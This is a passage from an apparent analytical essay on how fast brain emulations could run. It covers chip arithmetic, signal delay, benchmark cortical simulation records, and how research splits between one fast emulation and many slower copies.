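Hanson's calculation about circuits gives a very different answer with the speed and number of circuits in present-day chips.

A switching time of 1.5 picoseconds corresponds to a frequency of about 670 gigahertz. Engineers have built amplifiers that work at such frequencies, but the processors in large computers run at only a few gigahertz, partly because of heat and partly because each cycle has to leave time for a signal to pass through a chain of switches and the wires between them. If each cycle had to cover twenty of Hanson's fastest switches in a row, his speedup of 1.3 million would fall to about 67,000. At two gigahertz, a cycle takes 500 picoseconds and 10,000 cycles take five microseconds, so the speedup is 4,000.

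That still assumes enough circuitry for every neuron to finish in 10,000 cycles. Each neuron needs about 73,000 operations for 20 milliseconds of brain time in the five-compartment model that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, with event-driven synapses and one signal per synapse per second. To finish in 10,000 cycles, the computer would have to do about seven operations per cycle for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons. The 20,000 H100 chips in djbinder's central estimate can do about 670 million operations per cycle in total if they run at two gigahertz, so each neuron gets one operation about every 130 cycles and needs 9.4 million cycles to finish.

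| | Hanson's supposition | 20,000 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 1.5 picoseconds | 500 picoseconds |
| Cycles to compute 20 milliseconds of one neuron's activity | 10,000 | 9.4 million |
| Time to compute it | 15 nanoseconds | 4.7 milliseconds |
| Speedup | 1.3 million | 4.3 |

Slower cycles account for a factor of about 330, and having too few circuits accounts for a factor of about 940. The result is close to s = 4, the speed at which djbinder's central case runs out of arithmetic capacity. This agreement is expected because both calculations use similar figures for neurons and chips.

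An owner could in principle make up for the lack of circuits by buying more chips, but the chips would also have to exchange signals in time. About 19 million H100s, nearly half the world's supply at the end of 2026 on djbinder's figures, could do the arithmetic for one emulation at s = 4,000. However, djbinder's ceiling of about five comes from the delay between chips. Hanson's 10,000 cycles allow only 50 for each round of computing and communication if neurons exchange signals every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, as in the model above.

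Hanson's condition about energy is also hard to meet. The 20,000 chips draw up to 14 megawatts to run one emulation at s = 4. If power rose only in proportion to speed, an emulation at s = 1,000 would need 3.5 gigawatts, the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. At s = 1,000,000, it would need 3.5 terawatts, about the world's average electricity generation.

Even hardware as efficient as the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would need 20 megawatts at a million times human speed. If the machine had to be the size of a brain to keep signal delays short, it would have to get rid of 20 megawatts of heat from less than two litres.

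Hanson expects emulations to use much less energy than brains do at the same speed, because he assumes they will run on reversible hardware. Ordinary chips lose energy as heat whenever they erase information. Reversible chips would avoid much of this loss by keeping enough information to run their steps backwards, and by switching gradually. They save less energy the faster they switch, and would lose much of the saving at the highest speeds, so Hanson cannot count on both the fastest circuits and the lowest energy use in the same machine.

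### What special-purpose hardware could change

A thousandfold speedup depends on much weaker assumptions than a millionfold one. At two gigahertz, a machine could use 40,000 cycles to compute each neuron's reaction and still run at s = 1,000. It would need far more circuits per neuron than present-day chips provide, with memory and communication fast enough to keep them supplied with data, but it would not need exotic switches. Engineers might achieve this by designing chips only for brain emulation, with separate circuits for each neuron or small group of neurons.

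Sandberg and Bostrom cite early evidence that special hardware could help. Researchers had simulated a motor neuron on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The simulation ran at four times real time, about ten times faster than the software version. A more complex model uses more of the chip but runs just as fast, as long as it fits. The neuroscientist Henry Markram had suggested that such chips could speed up network simulations by up to a hundredfold. But simulating a single neuron involves no delays from communicating with other neurons, and Sandberg and Bostrom warn that large, densely connected networks would require new techniques.

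They also cite a 2008 study of climate modelling by Wehner, Oliker and colleagues, who found that custom processors based on cheap embedded chips could cut costs by a factor of 24 to 34 and power use by a factor of about 100. A hundredfold saving would reduce the power for an emulation at s = 1,000 from 3.5 gigawatts to 35 megawatts, which a single data centre could supply. The saving over an H100 would probably be smaller, because an H100 is much more specialised for arithmetic than the general-purpose processors of 2008.

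Sandberg and Bostrom expected dedicated hardware to be expensive to develop unless it had other uses. A state with emulations might pay for it anyway, but designing and manufacturing new chips would take time, during which rivals could catch up. An owner limited to existing general-purpose chips cannot turn them into dedicated hardware, however many there are.

Even with the right chips, the size of the budget may matter more than the top cheap speed. An owner with B = 1,000 cannot run an emulation faster than s = 1,000, so it makes no difference to that owner whether cost stays proportional to speed up to ten thousand times human speed or up to a million.

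## How signal delay limits speed within a brain and between minds

Adding processors shortens the time a computer spends on an emulation's arithmetic, but it doesn't speed up the signals between processors, which already travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. The faster an emulation runs, the larger the share of its running time spent waiting for these signals.

### One tick, step by step

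A computer that simulates neurons on many processors has to keep the processors in step from one 0.1-millisecond tick to the next. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work of a tick into four phases:

1. Update: each processor calculates the new voltages of its own neurons and records which of them fired.
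2. Collocate: groups of processors gather these records into compact lists.
3. Communicate: the processors exchange the lists.
4. Deliver: each processor looks up the synapses through which the firing neurons act on its own neurons, and adds the effect of each synapse to a queue. The queue has a slot for every coming tick, so a signal that takes two milliseconds to arrive in the brain goes into the slot twenty ticks ahead.

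Processors can run without exchanging signals for as long as the shortest signal delay between neurons, because no signal sent during that time would arrive before it ends. In the network that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated, the shortest delay is one tick (0.1 milliseconds), so the processors have to exchange signals at every tick.

Parallel threads (separate streams of instructions) also have to wait for the slowest among them. Schöfmann and colleagues ran their network on about 35,000 threads. They estimated that the average thread handles 2.7 active synapses per tick and the busiest about 18. The others sit idle until the busiest one finishes.

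At speedup s, the four phases together must take no more than 100/s microseconds, which is 20 microseconds at s = 5, one microsecond at s = 100, and 0.1 microseconds at s = 1,000. A signal travelling at half the speed of light covers 15 metres in 0.1 microseconds. If any two processors might need to exchange signals at every tick, a machine running at s = 1,000 would have to be less than 15 metres across, because at 15 metres the signals alone would take the full 0.1 microseconds and leave no time for computing.

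Anders Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives the same limit in general form. A machine whose parts must stay synchronized can have a radius no larger than the distance light travels in half a cycle, or a quarter of a cycle if the sender needs a reply. Larger machines are possible, but their parts must work for many cycles between messages.

### How far more chips can speed up one emulation

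Suppose one emulation runs on G chips. Let a be the computing that one tick requires, measured as the number of microseconds a single chip would need for it. If the chips share the work equally, it takes a/G microseconds. Let c be the number of microseconds the chips then spend exchanging signals. Each tick covers 100 microseconds of brain time, so

s = 100 / (a/G + c).

The LessWrong memo by djbinder gives a value for a. In its central case, each of 20,000 chips holds about 4.3 million neurons, and each neuron takes 345 operations per tick. At half precision, an H100 can do one tick's operations for all its neurons in 11.4 microseconds, which makes a about 228,000.

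The exchange time is much less certain. djbinder puts a round trip through a data centre network at about one microsecond, so c = 2 would allow two round trips per tick. The table also shows c = 8.6, the value that gives djbinder's estimate of about five times human speed.

| Chips for one emulation | Computing time per tick (microseconds) | Speedup if c = 2 | Speedup if c = 8.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
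| 20,000 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| 200,000 | 1.14 | 32 | 10 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.114 | 47 | 11.5 |
| No limit | 0 | 50 | 11.6 |

An owner with 200,000 chips could run ten copies on 20,000 chips each or one emulation on all of them. If c = 2, the ten copies run at s = 7.5 and together do 75 subjective years of thinking per calendar year, while the single emulation runs at s = 32 and does 32. The single emulation does 57% less thinking than the ten copies, but its sequence of thought is about four times as long as each copy's. If c = 8.6, it does almost 80% less thinking, and its sequence is only twice as long.

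As the number of chips grows, a/G shrinks towards zero and s approaches 100/c, which it cannot exceed however many chips are added. The earlier calculation that a million chips could run one emulation at s = 200 ignored signal delay. With c = 2, the same chips reach about s = 45, and with c = 8.6, about s = 11. To reach s = 1,000, the exchange would have to take less than 0.1 microseconds.

The formula also shows how the cost exponent α changes with speed. Solving for the number of chips gives G = a / (100/s − c), and from this

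α = 1 / (1 − s/s_max), where s_max = 100/c.

With c = 2, the exponent is about 1.2 at s = 7.5, 2 at s = 25 and 10 at s = 45. Running 1% faster takes 2% more chips at half the maximum speed and 10% more at nine tenths of it.

### How firm the ceiling of five is

djbinder reached the estimate of about five by looking at the time available per tick. At s = 10, a tick lasts 10 microseconds, which is less than the 11.4 microseconds of computing, so 20,000 chips cannot run an emulation that fast. At s = 5, a tick lasts 20 microseconds and leaves 8.6 for communication and for processing the signals that arrive at synapses. The figure of 8.6 is therefore what remains of the tick at s = 5, and nobody has measured an exchange that takes that long. More chips could share the synapse work, so the cap of 11.6 in the table is probably too low.

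Other parts of the memo suggest that even a speedup of five is optimistic for 20,000 chips. The 11.4 microseconds cover only the neurons. The memo's central total also includes synapses and learning, and would take about 23 microseconds per tick. That would limit the emulation to s = 4.3 even if the exchange took no time.

djbinder also assumed a fixed set of 20,000 chips, the number needed to hold the brain's state in memory. Giving an emulation more chips would raise its speed, as the table shows, but djbinder argues that no number of chips would get it past s = 100, because a tick would then be shorter than a single trip through the network.

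The formula treats c as constant, so it overestimates the speed of large machines. With more chips, messages travel farther and pass through more switches. When Schöfmann and colleagues went from four chips to eight in their simulation, its speed fell from 22.7 times real time to at most 15.6. The simulated neurons need so little arithmetic that the extra chips mostly added communication. A detailed emulation would have more arithmetic to divide among chips, so it could use many more of them before slowing down.

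Suppose c is 2 microseconds with 20,000 chips and doubles whenever the number of chips quadruples. It would grow this way if the chips covered a floor in a single layer and c consisted entirely of travel time. The fastest machine would then have about 100,000 chips and run the emulation at about s = 15. With 200,000 chips, the emulation would slow to about s = 13.

### Does a brain divide well among processors?

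On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson called emulation a very parallel process, meaning that many of its calculations can run at the same time. His book likewise assumes very parallel hardware. The LessWrong discussion described earlier, about running one emulation at s = 1,000, was largely a dispute over how parallel emulation is.

Vladimir Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, proposed the single fast emulation. He guessed that an emulation divided among a million machines would run about 500,000 times as fast as on one. He thought it might run even faster than that, because each machine would handle a smaller piece of the brain and access its data more quickly.

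Gwern's objection that the processors would mostly be waiting for one another rests on Amdahl's law. Under this law, a job can never take less time than the part of it that cannot be divided, however many processors share the rest. In the speed formula, c is the part that cannot be divided. Gwern made the comparison with GPT-3, a language model with more than 170 billion parameters, which would not run 170 billion times faster if each parameter had its own processor.

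The figures for H100 chips can be used to test Slepnev's guess of a 500,000-fold gain. If memory were no obstacle, one chip would take 228,000 microseconds per tick and run the emulation at about 1/2,300 of human speed. A 500,000-fold gain would bring it to about s = 220. A million chips could reach that speed only if c were about 0.23 microseconds. With c = 2, they would run the emulation about 100,000 times as fast as one chip, a fifth of the gain Slepnev guessed. Most of that gain would go into bringing the emulation up to human speed.

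The participant who raised the problem of traffic between processors illustrated it with a made-up example. In the example, running the emulation at human speed takes 10 units of computing and 1 unit of data per second, and each processor can supply 10 units of each. The participant concluded that adding processors would stop helping at about three times human speed. This is right only if all the processors share one connection of 10 units. If each has its own, as the example states, the limit is ten times human speed. The participant offered the numbers only to show that different resources run out at different emulation speeds, which is true either way.

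Slepnev proposed dividing the brain into small cubes that exchange data only with their neighbours. Slepnev also objected to the idea of a tick, because each cube could turn one continuous stream of signals into another without waiting for the whole brain to reach the same moment.

How well this works depends on the size of the cubes. Dividing a brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres among 20,000 chips makes each cube 3.9 millimetres wide. A signal travelling at 30 metres per second covers three millimetres in a tick, so it gets no further than a neighbouring cube. But the fastest fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second, or 12 millimetres per tick. That is about three cube widths, and about 120 cubes fit within that distance. With a million chips, the cubes are about one millimetre wide and about 6,000 of them are within reach in one tick. Few fibres are that fast, so they would add little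 traffic, but a chip still could not finish its tick until it had determined whether any such signal was coming.

The network that Schöfmann and colleagues used is a hard case for Slepnev's method. It represents one square millimetre of cortex, and its sideways connections are random, so no arrangement of its neurons on the chips would keep most signals local. The parts of a whole brain are much farther apart, and many of its connections are short. Schöfmann and colleagues expect that models in which activity stays within a small region could make better use of larger machines. Nobody has tried this with a detailed model of a whole human brain, so neither side of the LessWrong debate has direct test results.

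Long-range connections also take up room. *The physics of information processing superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a paper on the physical limits of very large computers, describes a design for a 9,000-kilometre sphere made mostly of a diamond-like material. Only 1% of its connections are long-range, but the connections fill more than 99.9% of the volume, and the processors and memory form a layer 1.35 kilometres thick at the surface. Wiring would fill a far smaller share of a building-sized computer, but it would still push the processors apart and lengthen the delays between them.

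### The slack that slow nerves provide

An emulation doesn't have to deliver every signal within one tick. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two distant regions of the brain, the computer has 10 milliseconds of brain time to deliver it. At s = 1,000 that is 10 microseconds of wall-clock time, a hundred times longer than a tick. The table gives this wall-clock time for connections with different delays, and how far a signal could travel in it at half the speed of light.

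| Delay in the brain | At s = 10 | At s = 1,000 | At s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10 microseconds, 1.5 kilometres | 0.1 microseconds, 15 metres | 0.1 nanoseconds, 1.5 centimetres |
| 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds, 15 kilometres | 1 microsecond, 150 metres | 1 nanosecond, 15 centimetres |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 millisecond, 150 kilometres | 10 microseconds, 1.5 kilometres | 10 nanoseconds, 1.5 metres |

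These distances leave no time for switches or for handling the message at either end, so the practical distances are shorter.

An owner can use this slack by dividing the brain so that only connections with long delays run between chips. If the shortest such delay were one millisecond, the chips could run ten ticks between exchanges, and the exchange would add only c/10 to the average tick. With c = 2, this would raise the cap on s from 50 to 500. On 200,000 chips, the average tick would take 1.14 + 0.2 = 1.34 microseconds, and the emulation would run at about s = 75. It would complete as many subjective years as the ten slower copies could in total on the same chips.

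No division of the brain achieves this completely, because every cut separates some neurons that are close together and affect each other quickly. The owner could place the chips for neighbouring tissue side by side, let only those exchange signals at every tick, and have them send messages to the rest of the machine less often. A signal travels a metre in under 7 nanoseconds, so most of the remaining delay would come from sending and receiving the message. Chips that exchange signals less often still send the same data, in larger batches, so the links between them need enough bandwidth to carry it.

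*Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* describes a similar arrangement for very large computers, in which each subsystem stays synchronized internally and communicates with the others on slower timescales. The brain already works somewhat like this. According to the post, signals between its parts take from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds, and a neuron fires at most about 100 times a second. Signals therefore take between a tenth and ten times as long as the shortest interval between a neuron's firings. This means a brain can function without all its parts being up to date with one another, but an emulation has to reproduce the same delays and cannot tolerate longer ones.

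Different hardware could exchange signals faster. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018) proposes artificial neurons that compute with superconducting circuits and signal to each other with single photons. By the paper's calculation, 100 trillion of them, filling a data centre of 100,000 square metres, could oscillate together a million times a second. Light would cross such a building, about 300 metres wide, in about a microsecond, so the whole network could exchange signals once per oscillation. Most human brain rhythms are slower than 100 cycles a second, which is at least ten thousand times slower than the network's oscillations.

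The proposal describes a network of artificial neurons and does not show that the hardware could emulate a particular brain. A chip one centimetre square would hold 8,100 neurons and about 330,000 synapses, or 41 per neuron, compared with about 2,000 per neuron in a human brain. At that density, a brain's 170 trillion synapses would cover about 51,000 square metres in a single layer. Builders would have to stack many layers to bring the most closely connected neurons within 15 metres of each other, and cool the stack with liquid helium.

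### How far apart two fast minds can be

Emulations that work together need to talk, and the faster they run, the longer any delay in conversation feels to them. If two emulations can accept a pause of 0.1 subjective seconds before a reply starts to arrive, then at s = 1,000 the pause can last 100 microseconds of wall-clock time. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip between emulations 15 kilometres apart. In general, they can be at most 15,000 kilometres divided by s apart, which agrees with the distances Hanson gives. He assumes that signals travel at the full speed of light. In optical fibre they travel about a third slower, which reduces the distance at s = 1,000 to 10 kilometres.

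The engineer Keith Henson made a similar calculation in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, but allowed two subjective seconds for the round trip, as in a telephone call with a long delay, so his distances are twenty times as large.

| Speedup | Greatest distance with a 0.1-second pause | Greatest distance with a 2-second pause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,000 kilometres | 60,000 kilometres |
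| 50 | 300 kilometres | 6,000 kilometres |
| 1,000 | 15 kilometres | 300 kilometres |
| 1,000,000 | 15 metres | 300 metres |

At the speeds that the memo and the formula suggest for present-day chips, the need for conversation hardly restricts where an owner puts the hardware. Emulations at s = 5 could hold a normal conversation between cities 3,000 kilometres apart. At s = 1,000, a question sent to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away would go unanswered for at least 6.7 subjective seconds, which is tolerable for written messages but awkward for a discussion. An owner with computers spread across a country could still run a team at that speed, but would have to put the members who talk most at the same site.

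Henson also estimated how many fast minds could live within conversation distance. He imagined a hollow sphere 300 metres across in the deep ocean, its surface covered with a single layer of computers, each ten centimetres wide. It would hold about 28 million emulations running at a million times human speed. Each would draw 20 kilowatts, and a litre of seawater per second would cool it. Every tenfold increase in speed cuts the conversation distance tenfold and the surface a hundredfold, so at ten million times human speed the smaller sphere would hold only 280,000.

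With Hanson's stricter limit of 15 metres, the same design at a million times human speed would hold about 70,000 emulations, more than enough for a research team. But Henson's figure of 20 kilowatts per emulation assumes hardware a thousand times as efficient as the human brain. At the brain's efficiency, each emulation would draw 20 megawatts and the sphere would have to get rid of 1.4 terawatts of heat, so power and cooling would limit the size of the team long before distance did.

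Henson overstates one delay when he writes that, at a million times human speed, a message to the other side of the Earth and back would take three subjective days. Light covers the 40,000 kilometres in 0.13 seconds, or about a day and a half of subjective time, which is still too long for conversation.

At any given speed, signal delay limits distances within a brain much more tightly than distances between minds. At s = 1,000, two processors that exchange signals at every tick must be within 15 metres of each other, but two emulations can talk from up to 15 kilometres apart. Hundreds of thousands of machines 15 metres wide would fit into a circle 15 kilometres across. If an owner can build one emulation that runs at this speed, placing others close enough to talk to it should be comparatively easy.

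Conversation distance matters more for the large society that Hanson describes. He expects city centres to host faster emulations and those whose tasks depend closely on one another, though he thinks the very fastest would often be at the edges. He also expects speeds to fall into clumps, each about eight times as fast as the one below. Moving up one clump would cut the distance over which an emulation could converse easily to about an eighth, and the area to about a sixty-fourth.

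A reader of Hanson on LessWrong asked why every emulation wouldn't run at the top cheap speed if cost is proportional to speed. One answer was that faster emulations have to be closer together, where space is more expensive, so they would run only as fast as their work required. The reader was not convinced, and replied that a fast emulation would have plenty of others within range even at a cheap site, and could slow down for the occasional conversation with someone far away. This is a strong reply for an owner with one project, because the team members mainly need to reach each other.

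## How fast large neural simulations run today

Neuroscientists have timed simulations of small pieces of cortex and of networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but nobody can time an emulation of a human brain. The fastest simulation of a small piece of cortex with realistic wiring runs 22.7 times as fast as real time. The fastest reported simulation of 86 billion neurons runs 65 times slower than real time.

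### The benchmark and its records

Most speed comparisons use Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's 2014 model of a square millimetre of cortex, the same model that Schöfmann and colleagues simulated. It has 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. Each neuron is a single compartment whose voltage decays over time, changes when signals arrive, and resets when the neuron fires. The network is far too small to think, but it is a demanding test for a computer because each neuron has about 3,900 synapses, a realistic number for cortex.

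At first, computers took several minutes to simulate one second of the model's activity. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews the attempts to speed up the simulation. In 2018, SpiNNaker, a machine made of many low-power processors, ran the model 20 times slower than real time. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019), in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*, reached real time on the same type of chip by giving different jobs to different groups of processor cores, and sustained that speed for runs of 12 hours.

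| Year | Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Energy per signal at a synapse (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One V100 graphics chip | 0.54 | 470 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1 | 601 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 345 reconfigurable chips | 4 | 284 |
| 2022 | Four server processors | 1.9 | 480 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 graphics chip | 3.7 | 74 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 boards with reconfigurable chips | 20 | 48 |
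| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 13 |

The results for server processors and for the RTX 4090 were records only for those types of hardware, because IBM's machine had already reached four times real time. The energy figures are only roughly comparable, since Graphcore's covers only the chips and neuroAIx's covers whole boards.

The IBM team also tried more complicated neuron models. According to *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time* (2022), these reduced the simulation's speed by at most a few percent, so the arithmetic for the neurons did not limit its speed on that machine.

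### Why eight chips were slower than four

Schöfmann and colleagues set the 2026 record on four Graphcore chips, the fewest that could hold the model in their built-in memory. On eight chips, the time per tick rose from 4.4 microseconds to 6.4, which slowed the simulation to 15.6 times real time.

The extra chips cut the number of neurons per core from about 13 to about seven, but updating neurons was already the smallest part of each tick. Delivering signals to synapses took longest, and with eight chips the signals had to travel between more chips. Each tick took two microseconds longer even though each core had less computing to do, so communication and other overheads must have grown by more than two microseconds.

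On eight such chips, two copies of the model would together simulate 45 seconds of brain time per second, while one copy using all eight would simulate 15.6. The single copy would also run more slowly than either of the two.

Other hardware has reached a similar limit. In 2018, researchers ran the benchmark on a cluster of 32 ordinary computers and got the best speed with only 12 of them.

neuroAIx reached 20 times real time with a tick of five microseconds. Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues (2023), in *neuroAIx-Framework*, calculate that a fully loaded board needs only about 1.5 microseconds of this to update its neurons. The boards also have to fetch synapse records from separate memory chips and exchange signals. A signal may have to pass through another board on its way, so each board checks twice per tick that its neighbours' signals have arrived.

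Each board synchronises only with the boards it connects to directly, so a brief delay on one does not immediately stop the rest. This method works and is close to Slepnev's proposal to run an emulation without a common tick, but each board still depends on its neighbours at every tick.

### The aim of a hundred times real time

Neuroscientists want to simulate the benchmark at 100 times real time, mainly to study learning, which can take hours or days. At 22.7 times real time, a day of brain activity already takes about an hour to simulate. Senk and colleagues point out that running many simulations at once is often no substitute for speed, because researchers need the result of one before they know what to try next. An owner might want one fast emulation for the same reason.

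At 100 times real time, each tick of the simulation lasts one microsecond. Sending a message between computers would take about half a tick on a modern high-speed network and about five ticks on an older one. On graphics chips, the time needed to start tasks also limits speed. GeNN, a widely used program, starts four separate tasks on the chip per tick, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds to start. The total delay of at least ten microseconds per tick limits the simulation to about ten times real time, however fast the chip calculates.

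Senk and colleagues expect conventional processors and graphics chips to struggle to reach even ten times real time without much better algorithms. They think a hundred times real time is plausible for designs like SpiNNaker and neuroAIx if they are built with smaller transistors. They assume that speed rises with the square of the reduction in transistor size. neuroAIx uses chips made with a 28-nanometre process, so a 12-nanometre process would be enough to make it five times faster. Chipmakers can easily do this today, but the links between chips would also have to get faster.

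The brain has about 570,000 times as many synapses as the benchmark, so even a hundredfold speed on the benchmark would not mean a hundredfold speed for a brain. At the density of the record simulation, holding those synapses would take 2.3 million Graphcore chips, which would draw about 160 megawatts. The pieces could all run at 22.7 times real time if they never had to exchange signals, but the parts of a brain do have to.

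### Analogue circuits and the choice of speed

Some machines don't use ticks. In BrainScaleS, developed at Heidelberg University, each neuron has its own analogue circuit, whose voltage changes as a neuron's does but much faster. Senk and colleagues give the speed of the original version, built on a single silicon wafer, as 10,000 times real time. The newer BrainScaleS-2 runs at about 1,000 times real time.

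These speeds are for small networks. Only a scaled-down version of the benchmark fits on the wafer. BrainScaleS-2 has 131,072 synapses per chip and 256 per neuron circuit, about a fifteenth of what a neuron in the benchmark needs. Schöfmann and colleagues note that the full benchmark would need more than 2,000 chips. With the same number of synapses per chip, a human brain would need about 1.3 billion chips, and signals between them would have to arrive in a thousandth of the time they take in the brain.

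The owner of an analogue machine could not trade its speed for more copies. A digital processor updates its neurons one after another, so at half the speed it has time for twice as many, if they fit in memory. An analogue circuit represents one neuron continuously, at a pace set by its electrical properties. Hardware that ran one emulation at s = 1,000 therefore could not run a thousand emulations at human speed. The budget rule does not apply to such hardware, because running more copies requires more of it.

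The owner could run several emulations in turn, but each switch would require reading out the state of every neuron and synapse and loading the next emulation's state. Analogue circuits also differ slightly from one another, so a copy might not behave exactly like the original unless engineers corrected for the differences. Analogue hardware isn't clearly more energy-efficient either. BrainScaleS used about 12 nanojoules per signal on the smaller model, almost the same as the Graphcore chips.

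### Models with billions of neurons

Larger networks run much more slowly, with one notable exception. The table gives the real-time factor, which is wall-clock time divided by simulated time, so a factor of 65 means 65 times slower than real time. The first two rows come from a survey in *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023).

| Model | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
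|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-sized cerebellum (2019) | 1 billion | Not given | 1,280 processors | 0.78 |
| Cortex on the K computer (2019) | 6 billion | 24.5 trillion | 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Whole human brain, Fudan University (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics chips | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual cortex (2025) | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics chips | 15 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | Up to 32 |
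| Whole human brain, CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not reported |

The exception is the cerebellum, whose repeating structure makes it easier to divide among processors. That simulation also used ticks of one millisecond, ten times as long as in the benchmark.

The Fudan model runs at about 1/120 of real time when its neurons fire 30 times a second. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports that it runs 65 times slower than real time when neurons fire seven times a second, and 79 times slower at 15. A straight line through the three results suggests that a nearly silent network would still take 45 to 50 seconds to simulate one second of brain time. Most of the running time at the lowest of the three rates therefore does not depend on how often neurons fire, and lower firing rates alone would not bring the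 model close to real time.

This is far from djbinder's estimate that 20,000 H100 chips could run an emulation at about four times human speed. The Fudan team used 70% as many chips, which were older and had a fifth of the memory each, and its simulation ran about 260 times slower than the estimated speed. Its model was also much easier to run, with single-compartment neurons, one-millisecond time steps and fewer than a third of the brain's synapses. Newer chips would close part of the gap, but closing much of the rest would require better software and faster communication, which nobody has demonstrated at this scale.

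The macaque model shows how connecting many chips slows a simulation. Each of its 32 V100 graphics chips holds about 2.5 times as many synapses as the benchmark, which a single V100 ran at a factor of 1.8 in 2018. If run time grew only in proportion to the number of synapses per chip, the factor would be about 4.6. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) measured 15 in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. The comparison is rough because the two simulations used different software, but Golosio and colleagues also name communication as the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons.

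The mouse cortex simulation has far fewer neurons than the Fudan model, but each neuron consists of hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. He thinks Fugaku could hold a model of a whole macaque brain, with six billion neurons, but warned that a model running on a supercomputer is not necessarily complete or accurate.

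CerebroSim has the most synapses of these models. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report runs of about 2,900 seconds but not how much brain time the runs covered, so the model's real-time factor is unknown. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. It ran 3.76 times as fast on four times as many nodes, which corresponds to the number of nodes growing as speed to the power of about 1.05.

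Extra hardware helped here, unlike in the Graphcore experiment, because there was far more work to divide. Even on the largest configuration, each core had about 7,700 neurons, compared with 13 in the record benchmark run. In a simulation of half a brain, doubling the nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 increased the speed only about one and a half times, so the hardware needed grew roughly as speed to the power of 1.6. At that point, the computer could no longer fully overlap communication with computation.

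Feng and colleagues also took advantage of how slowly nerves carry signals. The average message in their simulation had about 76 ticks to arrive, so the software could bundle small messages and send many early, while the processors were still computing. This made the simulation 59 to 262% faster than with standard communication routines.

### What the models leave out

CerebroSim's synapses are random and never change, so it can save memory by regenerating them from a formula whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them. In a test on part of the model, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. An emulation could not use this method, because a particular person's synapses follow no such formula and change as the person learns. Kauth and colleagues rejected it for neuroAIx because it rules out both learning and the wiring of a real piece of tissue. Golosio and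 colleagues write that the Fudan model, like CerebroSim, does not store individual synapses.

The benchmark's accuracy tests would not detect the loss of a person's memories. They check whether the neurons' firing rates, firing regularity and correlations with one another match those in a reference simulation. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same even if every synapse in a group is given the group's average strength. Matching these statistics is enough for studying how cortex behaves in general, but an emulation has to preserve the differences between individual synapses.

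Small timing errors also matter more in an emulation. Lu and colleagues found that their one-millisecond ticks produced voltage errors of about 5% over one second of brain time, and that these errors tended to grow in longer runs. They considered this acceptable for comparing the simulation with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds, but an emulation working on a research project would need to think coherently for subjective months or years.

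None of the three largest human and mouse models includes learning. The Fudan model also omits the delays between neurons, which leaves more leeway in when the computer delivers signals. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) suggests that learning and realistic dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, could eventually make neurons take more computation to simulate than synapses.

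Senk and colleagues expect that simulating learning would slow even the one-millimetre benchmark, and write that the best current software still cannot be used to study learning in larger models. The record speeds therefore come from networks that cannot form memories, and nobody has measured how fast a brain-sized network that can learn would run.

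## How research divides between one fast mind and many slower ones

How much an owner gains from a faster emulation depends on the hardware and on how much of the work must be done one step after another.

### Amdahl's law and the time a project takes

Suppose a project takes W years of thinking at human speed, and L of those years form a dependent chain, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The other W − L years of work can be divided among any number of workers. Amdahl's law, which limits how far extra processors can speed up one emulation, applies to a team of workers too. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a paper about systems built from AI agents, writes it as

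S = 1 / ((1 − F) + F/N),

where F is the share of the job that can be divided, N is the number of workers, and S is how many times sooner they finish than one worker would. If F = 0.99, a thousand workers finish 91 times sooner than one, and no number of workers can finish more than 100 times sooner.

Emulations can also run faster. Only one copy at a time can work on the chain, so the chain takes L/s years of wall-clock time at speedup s. All n copies share the rest, which takes (W − L)/(n × s) years. The total thinking time is

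T = L/s + (W − L)/(n × s).

If cost is proportional to speed, the budget rule fixes n × s at B, and the formula becomes

T = L/s + (W − L)/B.

The second term no longer depends on how the owner divides the hardware. Running more emulations at a lower speed therefore lengthens the chain without speeding up the rest, so the project finishes sooner with fewer, faster ones. The table shows this for a 1,000-year project with a ten-year chain and a budget of B = 1,000.

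| Copies (n) | Speedup (s) | Time for the chain | Time for the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 years | 0.99 years | 11 years |
| 100 | 10 | 1 year | 0.99 years | 2 years |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 years | 0.99 years | 1.1 years |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 years | 0.99 years | 1 year |

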